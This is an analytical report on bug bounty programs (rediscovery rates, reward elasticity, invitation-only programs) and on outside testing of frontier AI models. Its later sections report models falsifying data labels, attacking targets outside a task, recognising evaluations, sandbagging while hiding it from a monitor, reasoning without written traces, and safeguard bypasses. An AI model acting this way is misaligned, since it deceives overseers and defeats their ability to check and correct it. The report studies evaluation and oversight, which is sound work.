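Suppose an expert has 40 valid findings, and other people would have found three-quarters of them. If she leaves, the program loses 10. Suppose also that twenty occasional researchers have two findings each, also 40 in total, but other people would have found only a quarter of those. If all twenty leave, the program loses 30. If the shares were reversed, the program would lose 30 findings without the expert and 10 without the other twenty.

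Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* that a report has little value if the company's own team would have found the flaw before any attacker, or if no attacker would ever have found it. When many people can find a flaw, losing one researcher therefore matters less, but the flaw is more dangerous if nobody reports it, because attackers can find it too.

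The largest data set on rediscovery comes from two web browser projects, Firefox and Chromium (the open-source basis of Google Chrome). Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, the earliest from 2008. They counted a report as a rediscovery if a different person had already reported the same flaw. They also separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary users run, from flaws that affected only development releases, which mainly testers use.

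| | Chromium stable | Chromium development | Firefox stable | Firefox development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Flaws with a second finder | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Average days until fixed | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Earlier estimates were similar but relied on much less data. For example, Sivagnanam and colleagues cite a 2005 study of Microsoft's security bulletins that found a 7.7% rediscovery rate based on 14 flaws.

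The recorded rates of rediscovery understate how many flaws other people would eventually have found. Once engineers fix a flaw, nobody can find it again, and in the development releases of Chromium a fix took only 12 days on average. Researchers may also find a flaw, learn that someone has already reported it and not bother to file a duplicate. If the original finders left, the share of findings lost would therefore be smaller than the roughly 90% that the rates suggest.

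Atefi and colleagues partly corrected for this by looking only at flaws that were still unfixed on a given day. The probability that someone rediscovers such a flaw on day t after the first report is about 0.01 × t^-0.70 for Chromium and 0.01 × t^-0.61 for Firefox. It falls from about 1% on day 1 to between 0.2% and 0.25% on day 10. Adding up the daily probabilities suggests that about 10% of Chromium flaws and 13% of Firefox flaws would have a second finder within 100 days if nobody fixed them. These estimates are rough because the published factor of 0.01 has only one significant digit and could be off by up to half.

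Even with this correction, most browser flaws would go without a second report for months. Atefi and colleagues interpret the rapid early decline as a sign that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others can stay hidden for a long time. A researcher whose findings come mostly from that pool is easy to replace, however many she reports.

A comparison of Chromium's releases suggests that adding people doesn't always greatly increase how often they find the same flaws. Stable releases had about 6.5 times as many external reporters as development releases, and their flaws stayed open about 6.5 times as long, but the share of flaws found by a second person was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because people have already found many of the easy ones during development. People working on stable releases may also search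 in more varied ways, which would also reduce overlap.

In both browsers, researchers rediscovered critical flaws more often than most other flaws. Atefi and colleagues suggest this is partly because higher rewards attract more people to look for severe flaws. An expert's most valuable findings may therefore be easier to replace than their price implies.

Atefi and colleagues also compared reports from outsiders with those from the browser makers' own teams. Outsiders filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports. In Chromium, internal teams most often reported memory buffer errors, where the software reads or writes outside its assigned memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the software had already released. In Firefox, memory buffer errors were the most common type in both groups, but outsiders reported most often on the code that handles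 web page content, while employees reported most often on part of the JavaScript engine.

The internal and external reports also differed significantly in severity and programming language, though with thousands of reports, even fairly small differences are statistically significant. Atefi and colleagues conclude that outsiders complement internal teams. Their argument is more convincing than the one based on Maillart and colleagues' exponents, because it compares what the two groups found and not just how much. Still, employees might have found many of the flaws that outsiders reported if they had looked in the same places.

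Neither the rediscovery rates nor this comparison separates the top external researchers from the rest. The Chromium tracker records who filed each report, so one could calculate how often other people rediscovered the ten most productive researchers' findings and compare that with the rate for findings by people who had only one or two. If the top ten's findings were rediscovered much less often, those researchers would be harder to replace than their number of findings suggests.

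### How many people can replace an expert

Suppose one expert has a 0.5 probability of finding a particular flaw, four other researchers have a probability of 0.1 each, and all five search independently. The probability that everyone misses it is

0.5 × 0.9^4 = 0.33

so together they find it 67% of the time. Without the expert, the other four find it 34% of the time. Without the other four, the expert finds it 50% of the time.

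The expert's departure therefore lowers the probability that the group finds the flaw by 33 percentage points. The drop is less than 50 points, even though she finds the flaw half the time, because in about a third of those cases at least one of the others finds it too. If one of the four others leaves instead, the probability falls by less than four points.

Without the expert, adding ten people who each have a probability of 0.1 would raise the chance of finding the flaw from 34% to 77%, which is higher than the original five had. Adding seven would be enough to make up for her departure. But if everyone else has a probability of zero, the chance falls from 50% to zero when she leaves, and adding more people like them doesn't raise it.

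These cases can look the same on average. Suppose each researcher other than the expert has a 0.2 probability of finding any given flaw in one half of a program's flaws, and no chance of finding those in the other half. The average probability is still 0.1, but fourteen of these researchers would find only 48% of the flaws, compared with 77% if the probability were 0.1 for every flaw. Even a thousand of them would find no more than half.

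Independence matters just as much. If the ten additional people all run the same tool, they may succeed or fail together. They would then be equivalent to one searcher with a 0.1 probability of success, and the chance of success without the expert would rise only from 34% to 41%. Recruiting people who use different methods would help more than recruiting a larger number who use the same one.

In the example, the expert is better at finding every flaw, but on Wooyun, researchers outside the top did relatively well on the rarer types. An expert who looks only for SQL injection has no chance of finding a logic error in how a shop handles refunds. One occasional researcher with a 0.1 probability of finding that error is more useful for catching it than any number of such experts.

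## How rewards and invitations attract top researchers

In July 2024 Google more than tripled the highest reward in its main bounty program, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards had hardly changed since 2013, so the increase is a good test of whether more money brings better findings. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July to December 2024.

### Google's reward increase

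The 957 vulnerabilities they counted, from 487 researchers, include flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own program with similar rewards in October 2024. For comparison, they used the abuse and open-source programs, which kept the same published rewards and received 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers. They excluded findings from grants and in-person events. Google often aims these grants and events at top researchers and ran several after the reward increase, which took some of those researchers' time away from the ordinary program, so the measured effect is probably too small.

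Google sorts its systems into tiers. The maximum reward for Tier 0, the systems where a flaw could have global impact, rose to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed about the same. Google's reviewers also mark reports of exceptional quality, which Wang and colleagues call high-merit.

To measure how strongly researchers responded, they calculated an elasticity:

% change in monthly finds / % change in average reward paid

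Tier 0 finds rose by 900% and the average reward for them rose by 124%, so the elasticity is about 7.2. An elasticity above 1 means that finds grow proportionally faster than rewards.

| Finds | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| All, main program | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
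| All, comparison programs | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.14 | -0.70 to 1.80 |

The cost of each additional find depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose a program pays $1,000 each for 100 finds. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings 20 more finds but raises the total bill from $100,000 to $240,000, so each additional find costs $7,000. For Tier 0, Google's monthly payments rose from about $2,500 to $55,400, and it received three more finds a month. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in finds, each additional find cost about $17,600, only slightly more than the new average reward of $16,626.

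The Tier 0 estimate is based on very few finds. The monthly rates correspond to six finds in 18 months and 20 in the next six months. Chance is unlikely to explain such a jump, but the percentage increase depends heavily on the six earlier finds. If there had been 12, the elasticity would have been 3.2, and if there had been three, it would have been 15.3. The high-merit estimate is based on 27 finds before and 34 after. Its interval includes values below 1, so those finds may have grown more slowly than the reward.

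The average reward is also an imperfect measure of price, because it depends on what researchers find. In the comparison programs, the average rose by 76% even though the published rewards hadn't changed. Researchers may have found more serious flaws, or reviewers may have become more generous. Measuring price by the maximum reward, which rose by 222%, lowers the Tier 0 elasticity from 7.2 to about 4.

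When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud products, which account for nearly half of the 957 vulnerabilities, Tier 0 and high-merit findings still rose, but the total no longer did. The launch of the cloud program may itself have attracted reports, and a large grant in December 2024 may have drawn top researchers away from the rest of the main program.

All six authors list Google Research as an affiliation, three of them alongside a university, and Google has an interest in showing that it spent the money well. Outsiders can't check the counts because the data are proprietary. The paper does include less flattering results, such as the low elasticity for all finds.

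That low figure is close to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Sridhar and Ng estimated for the median on HackerOne. They concluded that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money, so companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. But they had no measure of severity, and Google's data show that the total can change little even when there is a large shift toward serious flaws. The weak response may also mean that researchers were already finding most of the easy flaws, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

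### Who responded

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted a report before the increase, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer flaws in total than before, but the decline was not unusual, since some researchers leave in any six-month period. They did find more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws, so they seem to have shifted their effort to the work that now paid best.

The number of newcomers barely changed, and the vast majority of them never found a flaw. But newcomers made a larger share of the finds than in the previous six months or in the second half of 2023, because a small group of them, rather than one outlier, found many flaws in their first six months. Google had yet to evaluate many reports from early 2025, so this group may have found more than the counts show.

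Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing incidental from professional researchers. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using Google's products, for instance at work. They need a reward large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising it further doesn't lead them to more flaws. Professional researchers treat bug hunting as a major source of income and choose where to look based on the pay. Most participants are probably incidental, which would explain why a large reward increase hardly changed the number of newcomers but did change what a few people found.

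This explanation is plausible, but the data don't show who is a professional. Perhaps everyone would like to earn $100,000, but only a few people are skilled enough to find a Tier 0 flaw. If the groups differ mainly in motivation, higher rewards could turn some incidental researchers into professionals, but if they differ mainly in skill, training would help more.

### New talent or talent from elsewhere

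The productive newcomers may have been more experienced than earlier ones, worked harder because of the higher rewards, or come from other companies' programs. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell, because they had no data on what researchers did outside Google.

Whether newcomers to Google's program would otherwise have found flaws elsewhere hardly matters for Google's own security, but it matters a lot for software security in general. Suppose ten newcomers find 30 flaws at Google and would otherwise have found 25 equally serious ones elsewhere. Google learns of 30 more flaws, but the total number found rises by only five.

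Wang and colleagues knew of no major reward changes at the main competing programs during the period, so Google became more attractive by comparison. If every company had tripled its top rewards at once, researchers would have had little reason to switch programs. They might still have worked longer or turned to more serious flaws, but the effect on any one company would probably have been smaller. An elasticity of 7 for Google therefore doesn't mean that the whole industry could get ten times as many such finds by paying more.

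Sridhar and Ng raise a related concern that growing competition could start an "arms race" in which rich companies lure the best researchers away from small ones. They can't tell whether this happens, because they studied the number of reports and not who filed them. Matching Google's newcomers to their accounts on HackerOne and Bugcrowd would show whether they filed fewer reports there after July 2024.

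### Invitation-only access

Besides raising rewards for everyone, programs can attract top researchers with terms designed for them. According to Trail of Bits, *Fixing a Hole* describes a small number of researchers as indispensable and recommends designing programs around them. It says programs should admit only invited researchers, pay more for each successive valid report, and give grants to talented researchers even if they find nothing.

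The argument for invitations is that the best researchers won't lose even easy finds to others, and the company will have fewer worthless reports to read. Only 4–5% of the bugs reported to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment.

The best data on this come from *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025), which analyzes over 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd from 2012 to mid-2021. The table compares programs that stayed public with programs that stayed private. The last two rows show researchers' average record when they first submitted to a program.

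| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs | 8% | 92% |
| Share of submissions | 50% | 50% |
| Share of unique flaws | 41% | 59% |
| Share of high-priority unique flaws | 34% | 66% |
| Share of money paid | 21% | 79% |
| Earlier unique finds per researcher | 10.6 | 97.1 |
| Earlier earnings per researcher | $1,480 | $27,908 |

Private programs got better reports, but their researchers also had stronger records, so this doesn't show that the same person does better work in a private program.

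Zrahia and colleagues also found that Bugcrowd's top 100 researchers, about 1.8% of the roughly 5,560 people who had ever received a payment, earned 44% of all rewards. The top 100 sent only about 20% of their submissions to public programs, so studies based on public reports miss most of their work.

Private programs become less active with age, however. Zrahia and colleagues studied 86 private programs that later opened to everyone and compared them with programs that stayed private. Opening brought an average of 23 more submissions a week, including about six unique flaws and seven duplicates. Ten more new researchers took part each week. Most of the surge faded within three or four weeks, though activity remained higher than in the programs that stayed private. Companies chose when to open and may have promoted their programs at the same time, so the comparison isn't a true experiment.

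Programs that opened to the public later gained more from doing so. The estimates imply about three additional unique flaws a week for a program that opened right after launch and seven to eight for one that opened after two years. Zrahia and colleagues therefore recommend starting with invited researchers and opening to the public once activity declines. This would also partly address an objection by Trail of Bits, which asked how anyone can earn an invitation without first having a chance to build a reputation.

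Sending more invitations may not have the same effect as opening a program to the public. In *Mercado Libre's Journey to a Public Bug Bounty Program*, published by HackerOne, Iacobelli describes six years of running private programs for Latin America's largest online marketplace. The number of researchers who accepted an invitation grew by an average of 250% a year, but this had no real effect on the company's other goals. The number of active researchers, meaning those with at least one valid report of medium or higher severity, stayed the same for two years in a row despite higher payments and a wider choice of targets.

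This is one manager's account of one program, and HackerOne sells such programs. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because Iacobelli says the number of researchers with valid reports grew by 8% in 2023. But a vendor has little reason to publicize that invitations stopped working. Iacobelli said they stopped working because the program had already reached nearly all the registered researcher communities in Latin America, whose members were often customers too. Customers tended to find more critical flaws, he said, because they knew the product and had working accounts and credit cards.

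### Rising prices and grants

A reward that rises with each valid report is meant to stop researchers from moving to another program. Suppose a program pays $1,000 for a researcher's first find and 10% more for each find than for the one before. Ten finds then earn $15,937, compared with $10,000 at a flat rate. Someone who finds a single flaw still gets $1,000, so the scheme makes earnings more concentrated even if findings stay the same. It would also encourage teams to report under one account, because they would reach the higher rewards sooner.

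Google's increase doesn't test this idea, because it applied regardless of how much a researcher had already found. Maillart and colleagues questioned whether companies could sustain steeply rising rewards, and noted that higher rewards have no effect on someone who can't find more flaws.

Grants remove the risk of working for months and earning nothing. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that pays $100,000 in three months of work. She would earn $10,000 on average, but nine times out of ten she would earn nothing. A guaranteed $10,000 grant could attract people who can't afford three months without income. But she gets paid whether or not she searches hard, so companies have good reason to offer grants mainly to people with strong records. This gives established researchers another advantage.

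There is little evidence on whether grants produce additional findings. Google's December 2024 grant went to a small group of top researchers, and Wang and colleagues say it drew these researchers' attention away from the regular program. This suggests that grants can direct where top researchers search. To learn whether a grant leads them to find more flaws overall, one would have to compare what they found with what they would have found without it.

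### Hiring the same people

Trail of Bits sees little difference between these recommendations and hiring a consulting firm to audit the code. On this view, if only a few researchers matter, a company may as well hire them under terms it can control. The argument has some force despite Trail of Bits' commercial interest, because a researcher who works by invitation and receives a grant regardless of results is already quite similar to a consultant.

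One difference is that a company can invite 50 people and pay most of them only if they find something. This matters most to small companies. Sridhar and Ng cite an estimate that an average bounty program costs $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two in-house software engineers in the United Kingdom. The estimate leaves out platform fees and the work of sorting reports, so the real cost gap is smaller.

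Top researchers often work for several programs, so if one company hired such a researcher full time, the others would lose her findings. A consultant can work for several clients, but only those that can afford her.

Maillart and colleagues say that recruiting through bounties would discourage people who don't expect a job offer and lead the others to adapt their behavior to getting one. Fewer new people would have a reason to join as the company filled its positions. They also say that choosing whom to invite to a private program is costly and shrinks the pool. Iacobelli similarly argues that if the same invited group keeps searching for a long time, the program starts to resemble outsourcing and loses the benefits of a crowd. He still recommends commissioning penetration tests, because the company usually knows the testers and can set them a specific objective.

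The choice between bounties and employment also affects how secure researchers' income is. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, argue that badly designed bounties rely on "a global pool of insecure workers" while companies keep releasing unfinished software. Employment would give some of these workers a steady income, but under the Trail of Bits proposal the jobs would go to those who already earn the most from bounties.

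### Live events and retention

Live hacking events combine invitations, high rewards and a deadline. *Live Hacking Events*, a HackerOne blog post by luke, describes two weeks of preparation followed by two or three days together in one city. HackerOne's page for prospective customers, also titled *Live Hacking Events*, lists averages of $800,000 in bounties and 180 valid reports per event. That is about $4,400 per report, four times the platform's average bounty in 2025. The event itself may explain only part of the difference, because the invited researchers are unusually skilled and the company chooses the targets.

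The number of reports Mercado Libre received typically rose 1.5-fold in months with an event, then returned to its usual level. It didn't fall below that level, so the events don't seem to have merely brought forward reports the company would have received a month later. Researchers may have taken some of the additional time from other companies' programs, but Mercado Libre's figures can't show whether they did.

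Past success makes an invitation more likely. For its 2025 events, HackerOne set aside places for its "Elite" researchers, with priority for those still active. Invited researchers could also nominate others, who had to pay for their own travel. Nominations let less established researchers attend, but only if they know someone who already has an invitation. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Get Invited*, researchers who accept an invitation but don't take part could lose future invitations.

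GitHub (2023) described an invitation-only program that offers proven researchers exclusive merchandise, contact with its engineers and more access to unreleased features. One of the criteria was at least $20,000 in earnings. Early access is probably worth more than the merchandise, because it lets researchers who have already succeeded look for new flaws before the public can, which gives them a better chance of reporting those flaws first.

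Most researchers don't stay with a program for long, even when the company tries to keep them. At Mercado Libre, the share who returned the following year rose from 21% in 2020 to 35% in 2023, and three-year retention rose from 9% to 16.5%. But these figures measure how many researchers stayed, not how productive they were. With the same 35% return rate, a program could keep the researchers who had found 80% of its flaws or only those who had found 20%.

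## Who tests AI developers' safety claims

AI developers let selected outsiders examine many of their models before release, much as a private bounty program admits only invited researchers. Some of the outsiders' findings appear in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains results from five named organisations and from four unnamed red-teaming firms, which try to make a model do things it should refuse.

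| Tester | What it examined | Access and conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Whether Astra stays within the limits of a task, and how easily it could evade monitoring | Astra's raw reasoning, in simulated environments | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version, with visible reasoning on two days | Three days |
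| SecureBio | Biological capabilities and safeguards | Versions with and without safeguards, including one that doesn't refuse harmful requests | Not stated |
| Irregular | Skill at cyberattacks | Sandboxes without public internet access | Not stated |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to harmful instructions hidden in outside content | A version with safeguards switched on | Not stated |
| Four unnamed firms | Ways around the safeguards | A test interface that showed where the safeguards had blocked a request | Not stated |

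OpenAI says how long the testing lasted only for Apollo, and doesn't say how many people any tester assigned. A researcher with an ordinary account couldn't repeat most of these tests, because customers can't see Astra's raw reasoning or switch off its safeguards.

A system card gives the developer's account of what outside testers found. Irregular also published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the same main result as OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

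### The same few organisations

Several of these organisations also tested other models. The table below covers seven releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. The GPT-5 entry draws on a report by METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, and the GPT-5.5 and Astra entries draw on OpenAI's system cards. The entry for Claude Opus 4.5 draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 draw on later Anthropic cards. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, count as one release and share Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

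| Organisation | Releases | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 6 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 5, Astra | Alignment, cyber skills, safeguards, monitoring |
| Apollo Research | 3 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Astra | Alignment, deliberate underperformance |
| METR | 2 | GPT-5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Catastrophic risks, AI research skills |
| Irregular | 2 | GPT-5.5, Astra | Cyber skills |
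| Andon Labs | 2 | Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Alignment |
| Gray Swan | 2 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Astra | Hidden instructions |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber skills |
| SecureBio | 1 | Astra | Biology |

The eight organisations appear 19 times in the table. AISI accounts for six of these appearances (32%), and AISI and Apollo together account for 47%. These counts are minimums. For example, the table leaves out additional external testers that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5's cyber safeguards. One of Gray Swan's two appearances is weaker evidence of external testing than the rest, because Anthropic reports a score on a Gray Swan benchmark that Gray Swan may not have run itself.

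AISI's share rises to 42% (10 of 24 appearances) if each subject examined counts as a separate appearance. AISI examined four subjects for Mythos 5 and two for Astra, and SecureBio examined two for Astra.

The table counts invitations that led to published results, so AISI's lead doesn't show that it finds more flaws than others would. Developers may prefer AISI because they can trust a government body with secrets, or because it already has working tests.

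Relying on one organisation also means relying on its methods. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. They applied the tests to four models, including Claude Opus 4.1. AISI later used what appears to be the same set of tests on Astra and found no sabotage. If these tests miss some kind of sabotage, they will probably miss it in every model AISI examines.

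### What short tests can show

Apollo tested Astra for three days in six environments. In one of them, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

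Suppose that Astra's reasoning mentions an evaluation in half of the runs, and that Astra never falsifies labels in those runs. All 17 falsifications then come from the other 5,000 runs, a rate of 0.34%, which is still far below Sol's. However, a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and counting mentions misses these cases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 didn't always express its awareness of being evaluated.

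AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the 12% overstates the danger, whereas Apollo's 0.17% may understate it. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

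AISI also examined skills that could help Astra evade a monitor, a second AI system that watches for misbehavior. It estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take 31 minutes. For Sol, the equivalent was 3.6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't check reasoning the model doesn't write out. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It had limited time, couldn't complete tests in which Astra works as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitors catch Astra overall.

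OpenAI tested this more directly, and its own tests produced some of the most worrying evidence in the card. It told Astra to answer questions badly on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform secretly.

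OpenAI's staff also found ways around the safeguards, while the four unnamed firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The staff's methods produced help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The firms may have tested after those fixes or searched less. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search used about 200,000 hours on a high-end chip, or 23 years on a single chip. OpenAI's testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It is hard to say how reassuring the firms' result is without knowing how long they searched.

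Outsiders may not get to test the version that the public will use. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and that external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. But according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, AISI couldn't run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. That is slightly overstated, since outsiders took part in the red-teaming, but OpenAI itself reported their results.

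### Bounties for AI safeguards

Developers also pay bounties for flaws in AI safeguards. OpenAI launched a $25,000 biology bounty alongside GPT-5.5, according to the news digest *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026). Anthropic lists an external bug bounty among the tests of Mythos 5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI's bounty is less than the $30,000 minimum that GitHub's invite-only program pays for one critical flaw.

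The digest interprets the biology bounty as a sign that OpenAI had limited confidence in its own tests, but a company confident in its tests could just as well offer a bounty as a cheap extra check. The size of the prize also doesn't show whether a few people find most of the flaws.

### Reviews of a written argument

Tests provide evidence about a model, but its developer still has to argue from that evidence that the model is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than Sol's did, but says it is confident in releasing Astra because the model respects restrictions more often.

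The second claim may depend on the first. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both models, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the number of flags could fall without any improvement in behavior. For example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 42% of Astra's, both models would have misbehaved about equally often.

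Other results suggest that the improvement is real. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. This result depends on what the models did, not on what their reasoning revealed. Still, someone without access to the model could find the weakness in the comparison of flags by reading the argument closely and asking how OpenAI obtained each number.

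METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. In October 2025 it assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen. It shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could also judge what the public version left out. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

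Anthropic made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in a sabotage risk report. METR reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised version received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that additional analysis could improve the report in some places.

METR was more critical of another argument about Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that this model and less capable ones posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low even if the argument for it was inadequate.

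A month later, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos 5, remained well below the level of the company's human engineers in AI research and development, and that METR's tests of the model were consistent with this. The two results don't conflict. A model might be unable to do an engineer's job even though thousands of copies could speed up part of it. A test that compares one copy with one engineer would then support Anthropic's claim about ability but leave open whether the overall risk is low.

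Reviews can also change the argument under review. METR's original review of the February section assesses the report as METR first received it, and its updated review covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both and recommended that readers use the original. If only the updated review existed, readers couldn't tell which weaknesses Anthropic had missed on its own.

The developer usually decides whether such a review takes place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an external review of a risk report. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report and should at least do so next time.

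### Time and independence

METR's reviews also take time. METR published its assessment of the February section on 8 May, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The February argument applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't cover Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had trained. Anthropic updated its risk assessment in the new system card, and a critic who wanted to check the updated argument would have had to start again.

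METR also ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026 on whether AI agents inside a developer could start operating without permission. It published the study as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study went further than a review of a developer's argument, because METR built its own case from its own evidence. The four companies let METR test internal models with visible reasoning and examine non-public information. According to METR (2026), it also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work.

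The study overlapped with METR's review of the sabotage argument, which METR published on 12 March. So within about a month, one nonprofit examined the risks at four of the largest AI developers and reviewed a written argument from one of them.

Longer access is possible when a developer agrees to it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the study, describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic. That is seven times as long as Apollo had with Astra, though one person embedded in a company does different work from a team testing a model.

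Developers also influence what testers can publish. For the pilot study, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over its public report. METR said the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. Its earlier work on GPT-5 had stricter terms. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said no other report on its website had required such approval.

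Outside testers can't cover every model even when developers would let them. METR is best known for estimating how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. It publishes these estimates on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that limited capacity may force it to measure some models late or skip them.

Releases can also come close together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and OpenAI published Astra's two days later. On 22 September, OpenAI added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An organisation that wanted to test both Mythos 5.1 and Astra before release would have had to test them at about the same time. If each developer had offered only three days, a team busy with one model could easily have missed the other.

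## What a small pool of critics implies for AI safety review

The argument from bug bounties to AI safety review has four premises:

- A few people find a large share of the flaws.
- Other people can't easily replace them.
- AI safety review is similar enough to bug hunting for both points to carry over.
- Critics turn to each new release and neglect older systems.

Bounty data support a moderate version of the claim about concentration. In *Fixing a Hole*, for example, the top 7% of researchers received 39% of bounties. The data don't show whether others could replace these researchers.

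There is a little direct evidence from AI review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that it lacked at least one of them.

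The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts. Those with more experience in AI and safety assurance immediately spotted more problems. But although some members had never worked on a safety case, the pooled lists already contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail.

Experience helped, but a mixed group also found a lot on a first reading. Barrett and colleagues don't report what each person found, so we can't calculate how much the group would have missed without its best reader. Other review teams could easily publish each reader's findings.

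### How AI review differs from bug hunting

A bounty program can usually confirm a software flaw by repeating the researcher's steps. A flaw in an argument is harder to confirm, because the two sides may disagree about what the argument claims. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues answered by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

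The top-level claim in DeepMind's case covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, though DeepMind could reply that the case is about deliberate sabotage and that accidents don't show how hard sabotage is to hide. Knight Capital is a weak example because it doesn't meet the reviewers' own standard of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike does, so the objection has some merit, but no test can settle it the way a working exploit settles a bug report.

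This also makes it hard to count findings. After Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections. Some of these were probably about real gaps that Anthropic had filled, while others may have come from misunderstandings that it cleared up. Anyone ranking critics by valid findings would have to decide which objections had been valid.

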